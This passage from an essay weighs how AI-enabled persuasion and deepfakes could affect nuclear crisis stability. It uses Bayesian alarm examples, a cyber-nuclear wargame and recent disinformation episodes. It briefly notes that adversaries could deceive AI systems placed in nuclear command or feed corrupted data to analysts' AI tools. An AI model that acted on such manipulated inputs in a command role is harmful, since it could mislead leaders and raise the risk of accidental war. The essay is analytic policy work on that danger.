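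An essay in the Journal of Democracy found no credible reports of significant defections from the Revolutionary Guards or the military leadership. American intelligence analysts also saw no evidence of large-scale defections, according to Iran International's *Tehran consolidating power amid war* (2026). Small refusals may have gone unreported, and being bombed may have made some officers more loyal. But if death threats from a government that had just killed their colleagues did not persuade many officers to defect, a chatbot's arguments probably wouldn't either.

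### Using a network before the enemy exposes it

A government that has secretly built a useful capability may want to use it before the enemy finds it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this choice for cyber attacks and compares it with deciding when to use a double agent to mislead an enemy. The owner of a secret resource knows what is at stake now but not what will be at stake later. In the model, persistence is the chance that the resource will still work next year if the owner doesn't use it, and stealth is the chance that it will still work if he does.

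If he uses it only when the stakes reach some minimum, its value is

value = qG / [1 − da + qd(a − b)],

where q is the chance that the stakes reach the minimum in a given year, G is the average stakes when they do, and d is the weight he gives to next year's gains. In one example the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, d is 0.9, and stealth is half of persistence. If persistence is only 0.1, he should use the resource at once, however little is at stake. If it is 0.9, he should wait for stakes of at least 3, which makes the resource worth about 6.5, compared with 5.9 if he always uses it.

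Some rare events in international politics matter far more than ordinary ones. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the same formula gives 16 as the minimum stake for use when persistence is 0.9. Low stealth also favours waiting, because the owner may get only one use.

*We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of this kind, made up of more than 50 false accounts on X that urged Iranians to revolt. The accounts dated from 2023 but were almost silent until January 2025. The researchers judged that an Israeli agency or a closely supervised contractor most likely ran them. The official who spoke to NPR denied this.

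On 23 June 2025, while Israel was reportedly still bombing Evin Prison in Tehran, one of the accounts posted an AI-generated video of the strike. Several international news outlets mistook the video for real footage. About half an hour after it was posted, the network began urging people to go to the prison and free the inmates. One post got 46,000 views, but most got very few, and the network failed to bring people to the prison.

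Silent accounts give investigators little to find, so their persistence is high. This favours waiting, and so do the rarity and very high stakes of a war. The accounts began posting before the war, however, and were still active in October 2025, so their stealth was also fairly good, which favours earlier use. The timing suggests that the operators timed the network's activity to fit the war, and nothing suggests that fear of losing the accounts hastened the war.

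The hacked prayer app, BadeSaba, is a clearer case of access kept for a single use, because a message to millions of people reveals the break-in at once. The app had more than 5 million downloads, and its users received the message "Help has arrived" shortly after the first explosions. In *Hacked App Part of US/Israeli Propaganda Campaign Against Iran*, Schneier (2026) inferred from the speed that a government had probably broken into the app earlier and then decided that this was a good use for it.

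Fear of exposure could lead a government to attack sooner if it were about to lose something valuable that was useful only during an attack. For example, it might have spent two years winning the trust of an enemy general's staff and then learn that a security check was due the following week. The threat of losing something minor, such as 50 accounts on X, would not be reason enough to start a war.

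AI may reduce this pressure by making lost access or accounts quicker to replace. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that hackers who expect to break in quickly have less reason to prepare access in advance, or to use it for fear of losing it. The argument applies only partly to false personas, because AI can write their posts in seconds but cannot give a new account a two-year history.

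### Whether the victim can answer in kind

An influence operation, unlike a nuclear first strike, leaves the victim's missiles intact, as well as the false accounts and staff the victim could use to respond in kind. An attacker that expects such a response has less to gain by going first. Iran has shown that it can reach into Israeli society. Israeli authorities cited by NPR say that in the last couple of years Iran recruited dozens of Israelis through the messaging app Telegram and paid most of them to stir up strife by starting fires or writing anti-government graffiti.

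Yet when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iranian hacking groups played no meaningful role in the first days. Bloomberg's *Iranian Hacking Groups Go Dark Amid US, Israeli Military Strikes* (2026) reports that analysts took their silence as a sign of how far Iran's capacity for online attacks and disinformation had declined. Israeli propaganda probably didn't cause that silence, but the case shows that a victim can't always respond when it matters.

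A response that uses influence can also come too late. A country that lost a town during a three-day delay gains nothing from a month of propaganda against the attacker. The propaganda may also have little effect if the attacker censors its own media. The victim can still retaliate by other means, and a nuclear power can always do so if its submarine crews follow orders. Influence could make a nuclear first strike attractive only if it interfered with retaliation by those submarines.

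### Motives for preventive war

Influence that works slowly is a poor reason for pre-emption, which depends on w. But it could lower P, which would add to a motive for preventive war.

Suppose a government expects years of foreign influence to capture its politics, so that its ministers and parties serve another state. If it values that outcome at −30 and thinks it certain, P falls from 0 to −30, and the threshold for striking falls from 0.60 to 0.43. It still would not start a preventive war, because even a successful first strike, at −60, is worse than capture. But in a crisis it would need less evidence of an enemy attack before striking. Jervis noted that one side's misguided military policy can help convince the other that its future is bleak unless it fights. An influence campaign could have the same effect, even if the state running it chose it because it seemed safer than force.

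Governments probably wouldn't go to war often to stop foreign influence. Closing false accounts, expelling agents or retaliating in kind would be far less damaging than a war, and a war might not stop the influence. Most of the measured effects of AI persuasion are also small or fade within months. If the influence did bring sympathetic leaders to power, they would have no motive to attack the foreign power. The most dangerous period would be before that, when the people in office believe that a foreign power is about to put their domestic opponents in charge.

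A rival's lead in AI could lower P much further. Better AI can speed up AI development, so a state that falls behind may be unable to catch up. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that this could give states an incentive to act before a rival's lead becomes self-reinforcing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also expects that some leaders may turn to preventive action if they fear a rival's monopoly on power. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that an adversary might think it could keep a limited attack from escalating into a larger war, and that belief would raise F. The paper calls such an attack pre-emptive, although the motive would be preventive.

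Aarne and Petrie consider an agreement to hold armed forces at roughly their present size, so that a lead in AI would not become a military lead. They doubt this would be enough, because AI might bring military advantages without new hardware, through better strategy, hacking or "extremely effective persuasion capabilities". Inspectors would find persuasiveness much harder to measure than the number of drones.

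Aarne and Petrie suggest that the leading state, instead of sharing its technology, might promise not to threaten other countries' sovereignty, above all by leaving their nuclear deterrents intact. It would prefer this option because it would keep its lead. A state that was falling behind might press for a guaranteed balance of power while it still had the strength to bargain.

A lead in AI may not be decisive. Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome. Others think that spies would soon close the gap. AI is also hard to count and its abilities are hard to measure, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead, and each may expect to win a war.

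*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that a leading state could keep its rivals from starting a preventive war by making them more confident that it would not use its lead against them. A state known for its persuasive AI would find this harder, because its rivals might take the reassurance for another influence operation.

### The cyber-nuclear wargame

The best experimental evidence on how people behave when they hold a secret tool against an enemy's nuclear forces comes from a wargame about cyber attack. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the results from 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in conflict with an equally strong neighbour. In the milder scenario, the neighbour had taken over a border region after stirring up a revolt there. In the more severe one, it had invaded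 and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

The researchers randomly gave some teams an exploit, a secret way into the enemy's nuclear command system that would probably stop the enemy from launching. Other teams learned that they had a vulnerability, meaning the enemy had the same kind of access to their system. Some teams had both, and some had neither.

The game tested three hypotheses: that uncertainty about a vulnerability might frighten teams into striking first, that it might make them more cautious, and that teams might trust their own exploit too much and therefore attack more aggressively.

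| What the team had | Nuclear alert, milder scenario | Used the exploit, severe scenario | Used nuclear weapons, severe scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Not given one | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Not given one | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the milder scenario. In the severe one, 9 per cent of teams did, all of which had the exploit. Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60 per cent in the milder scenario and 48 per cent in the severe one said it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. The vulnerability apparently lowered F as well as S, because a government that can't rely on its missiles can't rely on a first strike. The usual theory, by contrast, is that a vulnerability encourages an early attack because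 it lowers S.

The exploit raised F, or at least the players' perception of it. In the severe scenario, 43 teams planned attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces, and all but four included a cyber attack on the enemy's command system. The briefings described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost identical terms, with the same warnings about uncertainty, yet players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. More than 30 per cent of the teams that had no exploit included one in their plans anyway.

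The game had no live opponent to respond to the teams' moves, and only a few teams used nuclear weapons. The researchers also deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one was likely to be. The results are therefore better evidence of how people reason about such a tool than of how often they would start a nuclear war.

The overconfidence probably applies to influence too. Leaders can rarely test a secret influence tool on its real target, and they may assume, as the players did, that a covert tool is safe. The supposed effect on nuclear forces doesn't carry over, because the players had intelligence that their exploit would probably stop a launch, and an adviser couldn't honestly say that about a tool for persuading submarine captains.

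Teams in the milder scenario used information operations, along with diplomacy and sanctions, mainly to win international support and avoid escalation. This suggests that a government might use influence to put off fighting as well as to prepare for it.

Some teams responded to the vulnerability by giving lower-level commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or by planning to make the launch automatic. Governments might respond to AI-enabled influence in the same way. A government that worried about its officers' loyalty might find automation especially attractive, since nobody can talk a simple machine out of launching. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. They also warn that adversaries can manipulate advanced AI systems, so if an AI made the decision, an enemy might deceive it instead of the officers. A simpler machine would be harder to deceive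 in that way, but there would be no officer to question a false alarm.

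## False information, misreading and accidental war

An accidental war is one that neither side intends and that begins through a false alarm, misreading or loss of control. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false because he thought the Americans were unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and because ground radars showed nothing. The satellites had in fact picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds. If he had judged the alarm real, Soviet leaders would have had reason to fire their own weapons, according to QOSHE's *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025).

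The clouds would have set off that alarm even if both countries' missiles had been safe from attack and neither side stood to gain by striking first. But a first-strike advantage makes a false alarm more dangerous. The alarm raises a government's estimate of the chance of attack, and the advantage makes the government willing to act on a lower estimate.

*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) attributes much of the time pressure on leaders to missiles in fixed silos, which the United States is prepared to launch on warning of an attack. Without those missiles, the United States could wait for confirmation that enemy warheads had landed before retaliating.

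*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) draws on a RAND study to distinguish accidental from inadvertent escalation. Accidental escalation comes from unplanned events, such as a technical failure or a misidentified target. Inadvertent escalation comes from a deliberate act, such as a military exercise, when the side taking it doesn't realize how threatening it looks to the other. Threats of punishment prevent neither, because nobody has decided to escalate. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment and procedures, while preventing misreading requires better communication.

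### Cuba, the hotline and the rules for ships

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 produced both kinds of danger. Trinkunas and Lin retell a story from the political scientist Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*. A bear set off an intruder alarm at a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, and the alert spread to other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, it mistakenly triggered the alarm announcing that war had begun. An officer recognised the mistake before interceptors carrying nuclear weapons took off.

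During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped depth charges to signal Soviet submarines to surface, and the Soviet crews took them for a possible attack. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr (2020), in *Crisis Stability and the Impact of the Information Ecosystem*, write that the submarines had nuclear weapons, and that on one of them only a single officer's persistent opposition prevented their use. They also trace Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba partly to fear of a first strike, after intelligence reports that Kennedy's administration had considered one during the Berlin crisis a year earlier.

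Kennedy and Khrushchev needed hours or days to exchange private messages, so a message could be out of date by the time it arrived. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. It carried text rather than speech, which gave leaders and translators time to get the wording right. The hotline didn't limit any weapons, so it fits the definition of arms control only loosely, but its purpose was to make war less likely. During the Six-Day War of 1967, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft were flying only to investigate an attack on the *Liberty*, an American ship.

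The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with conduct that looks like an attack. American and Soviet ships had spent years shadowing each other at close range, and some had collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and signal what they were doing, and it banned simulated attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The two navies met regularly to review incidents. One proposed limit on AI, a promise between states not to imitate each other's leaders, would apply the same idea to video and voice.

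### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a government puts the chance of attack on a given night at 1 in 1,000. Its sensor raises an alarm in 90 per cent of real attacks, and also on 1 per cent of nights without one. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance of attack after one alarm as

(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.08.

Counting cases shows why the figure is much lower than most people expect. A million such nights would include 1,000 attacks, 900 of which would set off the alarm, and 999,000 quiet nights, 9,990 of which would also set it off. Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms, about 8 per cent, would be real.

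A second sensor of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first one's, would confirm 810 of the 900 real alarms but only about 100 of the 9,990 false ones. When both sensors raise an alarm, an attack is therefore under way about 89 per cent of the time.

Suppose instead that the second source is online videos and reports, and that somebody is faking enough of them to raise an alarm on half of all quiet nights. This source still confirms 810 real alarms, but it also confirms 4,995 false ones, so the chance that a confirmed alarm is real is only about 14 per cent.

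| Evidence | Chance of attack |
|---|---|
| One alarm | 8 per cent |
| Two independent alarms | 89 per cent |
| Two alarms, with fakery raising the second source's false-alarm rate to 50 per cent | 14 per cent |
| Two alarms, but the second source only repeats the first | 8 per cent |
| One alarm, while a second good sensor stays silent | 0.9 per cent |
| One alarm in a crisis, when the chance beforehand was 1 in 10 | 91 per cent |

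If the government doesn't know about the fakery, it will take two alarms to mean an 89 per cent chance of attack, when the right figure is 14 per cent. In the earlier examples, a government that gained a good deal by striking first had a threshold of 60 per cent, so it would now attack an enemy that was probably doing nothing. A government that gained little by striking first had a threshold of 90 per cent, so it would hold back, but by only one percentage point. Forces that can survive an attack leave less to gain by striking first, so they give some protection against fakes.

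If the government suspects fakery where there is none, it makes the opposite mistake. It reads a true 89 per cent as 14 and may ignore a real attack. An adversary can cause this without faking anything at the time, if earlier fakes have taught people to doubt the source. *Gaming Communication on the Global Stage* (Kumleben and Woolley, 2020) describes a mistaken civil defence alert in 2005 that ordered the evacuation of Connecticut. Almost nobody obeyed, because the order did not seem credible. Disbelief is safer in one respect, since it does not start a war. But a government that fears missing a real warning may hand launch authority to lower commanders or automate it, as some teams in the cyber-nuclear wargame planned to do.

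The independence of sources matters as much as their accuracy. If a television report and an intelligence summary both rest on the same fabricated video, they look like two sources but count as only one. Petrov had an independent check because his radar detected nothing. In the example, the estimate falls below 1 per cent when a second good sensor also detects nothing.

The effect of an alarm also depends on the starting estimate. If a government in a crisis already puts the chance of an attack at 10 per cent, a single alarm raises it to 91 per cent, above even the higher threshold. An influence campaign could therefore do its harm weeks before any alarm, by convincing leaders that their rival is preparing for war.

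### From influence to misreading

In *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, March 2026), Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, argues that AI makes such errors more likely. People need little expertise to use language models, so many more of them can now corrupt the information that governments use. In an extract republished by Genetic Literacy Project (2026), Lin says that synthetic material shapes early assessments and crisis briefings, often with more effect than traditional intelligence. That is hard to believe of a large nuclear power's warning staff, who have their own satellites and radars, but it is more plausible in the first hour of a political crisis, when a video may arrive before any other evidence.

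Lin also expects fakes to overload analysts, who have to treat every plausible false lead as possibly real. Even a fake that nobody ends up believing can therefore take up time when analysts have the least of it. Trinkunas and Lin add that people under time pressure fall back on mental shortcuts.

Lin illustrates the danger with three hypothetical scenarios: Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that triggers a crisis in Europe (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). In these scenarios, according to Drollette's *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (2026), AI shapes perceptions, contaminates intelligence and disrupts the signals that nuclear powers use to show their intentions.

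The NATO scenario has a precedent in Able Archer, a November 1983 exercise in which NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. It took place a few weeks after Petrov's alarm, and some Soviet forces went on higher alert. Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. A large exercise already resembles preparation for war, so a forged order or a faked video of crews loading warheads would not have to add much to make an attack seem likely.

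Imitations of a leader are easiest to correct when they concern what he wants his own side to do. In March 2022 a faked video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms, and he quickly answered it with a video of his own. A forged recording of a leader deciding to attack another country would be harder to correct. He would deny such a recording even if it were genuine, so the other side would learn very little from his denial.

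False material can also influence leaders through the public. In 1962 Kennedy's administration deliberated for six days before he addressed the nation, and the White House persuaded the New York Times and the Washington Post to hold back their stories. The delay was valuable because Kennedy and Khrushchev both reacted aggressively at first and became more cautious later. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr think such a delay would be unlikely now. The public might learn of a crisis before its leaders did, and the leaders would then be responding to rumours instead of explaining their policy.

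A leader may have a false idea of what the public wants. Kumleben and Woolley repeat a former Labour Party official's account of how campaign staff deceived their leader, Jeremy Corbyn, during the 2017 British election. The staff disagreed with him about strategy, so they spent about £5,000 on online advertisements aimed at him and his aides to make him think the campaign was following his instructions. A foreign state could use the same method on a leader who judges public opinion by social media.

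Of these dangers, Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr worry most about the loss of reliable signals and trusted channels of communication. Messages that took hours in 1962 now take seconds, but a government that routinely spreads false stories and denies obvious facts will find it harder to convince a rival during a crisis that its missiles are only on exercise.

False data may also reach the AI tools that analysts use to sort information. Trinkunas and Lin note that armed forces have an incentive to corrupt the data their enemies collect. They add that AI systems have very few real nuclear crises to learn from and may be unable to explain their conclusions. Users of a new technology tend to swing between distrusting it and trusting it too much.

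In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI elsewhere in the command system may still give leaders false confidence in the information they see, a less understood problem that the agreement leaves open. Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, asks what keeping a human "in the loop" would mean if the president's only information came from screens driven by GPT.

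Corrupting an enemy's data can sometimes make war less likely. A state might deceive the AI that searches for its mobile missiles, as Trinkunas and Lin suggest. The enemy would then be unsure of destroying the missiles, which would reduce the advantage of striking first. But the enemy would also know less about what the missiles were doing, and so be more likely to misread a harmless movement.

### Episodes since 2016

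In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, made a nuclear threat against Israel in response to a story on a fake news website, apparently without anybody checking it first. The story claimed that his Israeli counterpart had threatened Pakistan with nuclear retaliation, and Asif wrote on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defence ministry denied the story, also on Twitter, and Kumleben and Woolley report no consequence worse than embarrassment for Asif. The two countries were not in a crisis, and one public denial was enough to settle the matter.

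Russia made a far more serious claim in October 2022, when it alleged that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. Ukraine's advance was threatening to trap about 25,000 Russian troops west of the river Dnipro. *Six Days in October*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, follows the events day by day. On 23 October Russia's defence minister telephoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts to make the claim. The next day the head of Russia's radiological defence forces announced that they were preparing to operate in a radioactive environment. On 26 October Putin oversaw an annual drill that simulated a massive nuclear strike, and later that day he repeated the claim. The warnings stopped abruptly after 28 October.

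The American, British and French governments rejected the story at once, but could not tell why Russia was spreading it. CSIS gives five possible explanations: cover for a Russian nuclear attack, a veiled threat, a sincere mistake, an attempt to frighten Russians into supporting the war, and a distraction. Biden said he did not know whether Russia was preparing a false-flag operation, an attack that it would blame on Ukraine.

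Polina Sinovets is much surer of the answer. In her account (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), the world came very close to a second Cuban missile crisis. Drollette summarises her as arguing that Putin wanted to justify a nuclear strike in advance and to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while his troops escaped. CSIS considers a veiled threat one of the weaker explanations, because Russia made no clear demand and American officials saw no unusual movement of its nuclear forces. The evidence doesn't seem to support so firm a conclusion as hers.

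If a government might make a claim for any of five reasons, the claim alone should not change anyone's estimate much, just as an alarm from a sensor with a high false-alarm rate should not. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, likewise wants decision makers to separate threats that demand a response from noise that exploits nuclear anxiety. That was difficult in 2022 because estimates of the risk of nuclear use were already high. According to *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, the CIA director later spoke of a "genuine risk" that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons in that period.

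The claims affected what governments did. Washington encouraged India and China to publicly oppose nuclear use, and American officials later said this helped deter Putin. The United States otherwise responded almost entirely with statements and private diplomacy. It avoided measures such as bomber patrols, which Moscow might have mistaken for preparations to attack if it believed its own story.

AI played at most a small part in this episode. Drollette mentions deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people), but the CSIS chronology consists mainly of calls, letters, briefings and speeches by officials using their own names. A defence minister can lie by telephone without needing a convincing fake video. The episode also shows a limit of hotlines, since a direct line between governments can carry false warnings as well as reassurance.

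Russia returned to the theme on 24 February 2026, when one of its intelligence services accused France and Britain of considering a transfer of nuclear weapons to Ukraine. All three countries quickly denied it. Liang (2026) points out in *Russia Concocts Fresh Ukrainian Bomb Claims* that Russia had not suffered major battlefield setbacks this time, and that its most senior leaders did not take up the accusation. Both differences made the accusation easier to dismiss. If Russia ever has a real nuclear warning to give about Ukraine, it will have trouble persuading anyone.

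The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the best test so far, because two nuclear powers were attacking each other while AI-generated fakes reached millions of people. India struck Pakistan on 7 May, after gunmen had killed 26 people in Kashmir, and the two sides agreed a ceasefire on 10 May. *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025) examined 437 misleading posts on X. Of these, 179 came from verified accounts and only 73 carried a correction from other users. An AI-generated image of a ruined stadium in Rawalpindi got 9.6 million views.

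Another fake showed a Pakistani general admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Chatterjee (2025), in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, found that the voice was AI-generated and did not match his lip movements. Some newsrooms had already reported the video as real, and Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video* describes how they withdrew their stories. Much of the other material needed no AI, such as old footage from Gaza and video game clips that people passed off as scenes of the fighting.

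Some of these false stories moved from social media into the national news, where the coverage could look like independent confirmation. ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* calls this a reinforcing cycle. Indian channels falsely reported a coup in Pakistan and the capture of Islamabad. Kiren Rijiju, an Indian minister, shared a report that used a picture from a 2023 naval drill to illustrate an attack on Karachi's port.

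There is no good evidence that any of this changed a military decision. McClafferty drew on interviews with 30 Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former officers, and found that both sides thought they could control escalation and saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first. They may have been too confident, and their confidence encouraged them to take risks with conventional weapons. It also meant that each side started with a low estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack. The two countries' directors of military operations agreed the ceasefire over their own hotline, after diplomacy that involved the United States.

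The content of the fakes also made them less dangerous. Pakistan's generals knew whether there had been a coup and whether Karachi's port was still standing. A government can quickly check a false claim about its own side, but a false claim about what its enemy is about to do is much harder to check. On 12 May, two days after the ceasefire, accounts in India circulated a forged Pakistani government letter confirming a radiation leak. Pakistan could see at once that the letter was false, but other governments would have needed longer. If it had circulated during the fighting, they might have wondered whether India had hit a nuclear site.

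A few weeks after the crisis, the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) reported that false information was still obscuring what had happened. The two governments also disagree about how the crisis began. India blames Pakistan for the killings in Kashmir, Pakistan calls them an Indian false-flag operation, and fact-checking is unlikely to settle the dispute.

### How errors come to light

Leaders of nuclear powers have sensors, intelligence services and private telephone lines that an influence campaign cannot easily reach. In the worked example, if a third good sensor gives no alarm after two others have, the estimate falls from 89 per cent to 45, or from 14 per cent to less than 2. These sources are a strong protection against false information where a government has them and waits for their reports. The protection is weaker for a minister who uses his own Twitter account to answer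 threats, or for a leader who prefers social media to his intelligence briefings.

Independent sources can also correct a government's mistakes. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr think that a secret deployment like the one in Cuba is less likely today, because satellite images would reveal it sooner. Trinkunas and Lin expect that AI could also help analysts pick out real signals, and that satellites may give leaders more time to understand a crisis. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr caution, however, that people who get more information, faster, may still misinterpret it.

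Corrections also take time. Improve the News' *UN Security Council rejects Russian call for bio weapons probe* reported that international inspectors visited three Ukrainian sites at Kyiv's request and found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. Their finding came in early November 2022, several days after Russia's warnings had ended. In 2018 the authorities in Hawaii sent out a false missile alert by mistake. The governor spent 15 minutes getting into his Twitter account, and the authorities took 38 minutes in all to cancel the alert, longer than a missile from North Korea would need to arrive.

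A correction may not reach the people who believed the error. The Indian government began publishing fact-checks during the fighting in May 2025, but several outlets ignored them, according to a Network of Women in Media statement quoted in the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty*. Neog, in *A Live-Streamed Crisis*, found that India's fact-checking had improved since 2019 but still could not keep up with the spread of fakes. She saw no evidence that governments had lost control of information.

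Nobody has traced a war to an AI-made fake. The nearest parallel is probably the Ems telegram of 1870, which the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck shortened to make it sound insulting and then released to the press. France declared war within a week, amid public anger. But Bismarck wanted that war, so it was not accidental.

The absence of a recent case is only somewhat reassuring, because there have been few tests. Even if each of the episodes of 2016, 2022, 2025 and 2026 had carried a one in ten chance of war, which is surely too high for the 2016 episode, there would still have been about a two in three chance that none of them led to war.

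## Limiting the damage if war comes

The second purpose of arms control is to reduce the harm a war does, whether it starts by mistake or by plan. Before a war, governments can agree to give up certain weapons or to spare certain targets, such as hospitals. Once a war has begun, they can try to limit the fighting and leave a way to end it.

Damage limitation also covers weapons and defences built to reduce the harm from a war, such as missile interceptors and missiles accurate enough to destroy the enemy's before launch. These can work against the aim of preventing war.

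### Limited war as arms control

Schelling regarded the limits that enemies observe in wartime as arms control reached without negotiation. Several of his examples are recognisable from the Korean War. The superpowers treated sending weapons to an ally as different from sending troops, and sending "volunteers" as different from sending regular soldiers. An airfield inside the disputed country was a fair target, but an aircraft carrier offshore might not be. He also expected Washington and Moscow to go to some length to keep their troops from fighting each other.

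Like the pause in nuclear testing, these limits lasted only while each side expected the other to keep them. Schelling admitted that most were arbitrary, but a coastline or a line of latitude can serve as a limit even if it favours one side.

Schelling applied the same idea to nuclear war. He thought that an attacker might want a truce if things went badly, though most people assumed that such a war would go on until the weapons ran out. He also thought that the attacker might have no urgent military reason to kill the other side's people, and would be able to bargain with their lives, because a threat to kill them works only while they are alive.

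Stopping such a war would be difficult. If Moscow urgently offered to surrender, Washington would want proof that the Soviet weapons were gone, because even an hour's pause might help Moscow prepare another attack. Believing a false offer or ignoring a genuine one would be disastrous. The losing side might also have to keep some nuclear weapons, since nothing else could hold the winner to its promises. Schelling therefore wanted both governments to think in peacetime about how they would communicate and inspect each other's forces. He acknowledged the danger that an enemy who learns a nuclear war might be survivable has less reason to avoid one.

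### How well enemies keep the rules

The political scientist James Morrow tested whether enemies keep limits once they are fighting. His study covers 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, according to Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), Morrow graded how each side treated the other on matters such as prisoners, civilians, poison gas and ceasefires. Of the 947 cases he had the evidence to grade, 41 per cent showed full compliance with the rules and 32 per cent high compliance. Compliance was low in 21 per cent, and in 6 per cent one side more or less ignored the rules.

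Reciprocity was the main factor in whether the two sides followed the rules. On the four-grade scale, they were within one grade of each other in over 90 per cent of cases. Once one side had broken a rule, the chance that the other would break it within five days was almost five in six. Retaliation seldom spread from one kind of violation to another. An army whose prisoners were mistreated might mistreat prisoners in return, but it did not usually respond with gas.

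States at war complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons, next best with those on ceasefires, and worst with those on prisoners and civilians. Morrow thinks this is because soldiers can't use gas unless their commanders issue it, while anyone with a rifle can shoot a civilian. If individuals can easily break a rule, the enemy can't tell whether a violation was policy, and may retaliate against a government that was trying to comply.

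The bombing of cities in 1940 shows how a mistake can end restraint. Britain and Germany at first bombed only military targets, as Lamberth and Scharre recount. In August, German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler launched the Blitz.

Treaties helped mainly by strengthening reciprocity. When both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, each responded more strongly to the other's conduct, by 28 to 162 per cent depending on the comparison. Ratification alone made little difference except for democracies, which behaved better than other states when they had ratified a treaty. They behaved worse than other states when they had not, partly because they carried out most of the large bombing campaigns, which no treaty covered.

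Rules also fail when they put one side at a disadvantage. In the First World War, the law required submarines to surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship. Germany tried to comply at first, but surfacing exposed its submarines to attack by even lightly armed ships. Posner notes in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy* that a state may gain from breaking such a rule even if its enemy then breaks it too.

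Morrow graded whole wars, so he could not trace each violation and the response to it. Where both sides behaved well, he also could not tell whether the cause was fear of retaliation or self-restraint. The record on gas may be good partly because gas has limited value as a weapon, since Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control works most often for weapons that are not especially useful. Morrow's study is still good evidence that enemies can restrain each other during a war, though they do so less well when many people are able to break the rules.

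### How limiting damage can make war more likely

Schelling extended his point about cruel weapons to fallout, asking whether governments should want to ban nuclear bombs that produce a lot of it. Fallout acts too slowly to help an attacker much, because an attacker mainly wants to limit retaliation, but it makes retaliation more terrible. A ban could save many lives in a war, but it could also make starting one slightly less frightening.

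Missile defences raise the opposite problem. Suppose that each side has 1,000 warheads, that a first strike would destroy 900 of the enemy's, and that one side builds 100 perfect interceptors. If the enemy fires all 1,000 warheads first, 900 get through. If the side with the interceptors strikes first, the enemy has only 100 warheads left and the interceptors can stop them all. The interceptors therefore give their owner little protection unless it strikes first.

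This raises F, the value of attacking in the formula for striking first, much more than it raises S, the value of being attacked. In the earlier case, where F was −90 and S was −100, a government would attack only if it thought an enemy attack was at least 90 per cent likely. If a defence improved F to −60 and S to −98, the threshold would fall to about 61 per cent. Accurate missiles have a similar effect, because they can limit damage by destroying the enemy's missiles in their silos, but only if they arrive before the enemy fires.

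One way to compare the two purposes is to multiply the chance of war by the harm it would do. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million people and has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the expected loss is a million lives a year. A defence that halved the deaths would lower the expected loss to half a million if the chance of war stayed the same, but raise it to 1.5 million if the chance tripled. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so people who agree on the arithmetic can still disagree about missile defence.

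### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union faced this choice in the 1960s. President Johnson's government wanted to limit missile defences, partly because it feared a costly race to build them. President Nixon took office in 1969 wanting to build some. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes how a divided American government accepted a treaty that its members understood in different ways.

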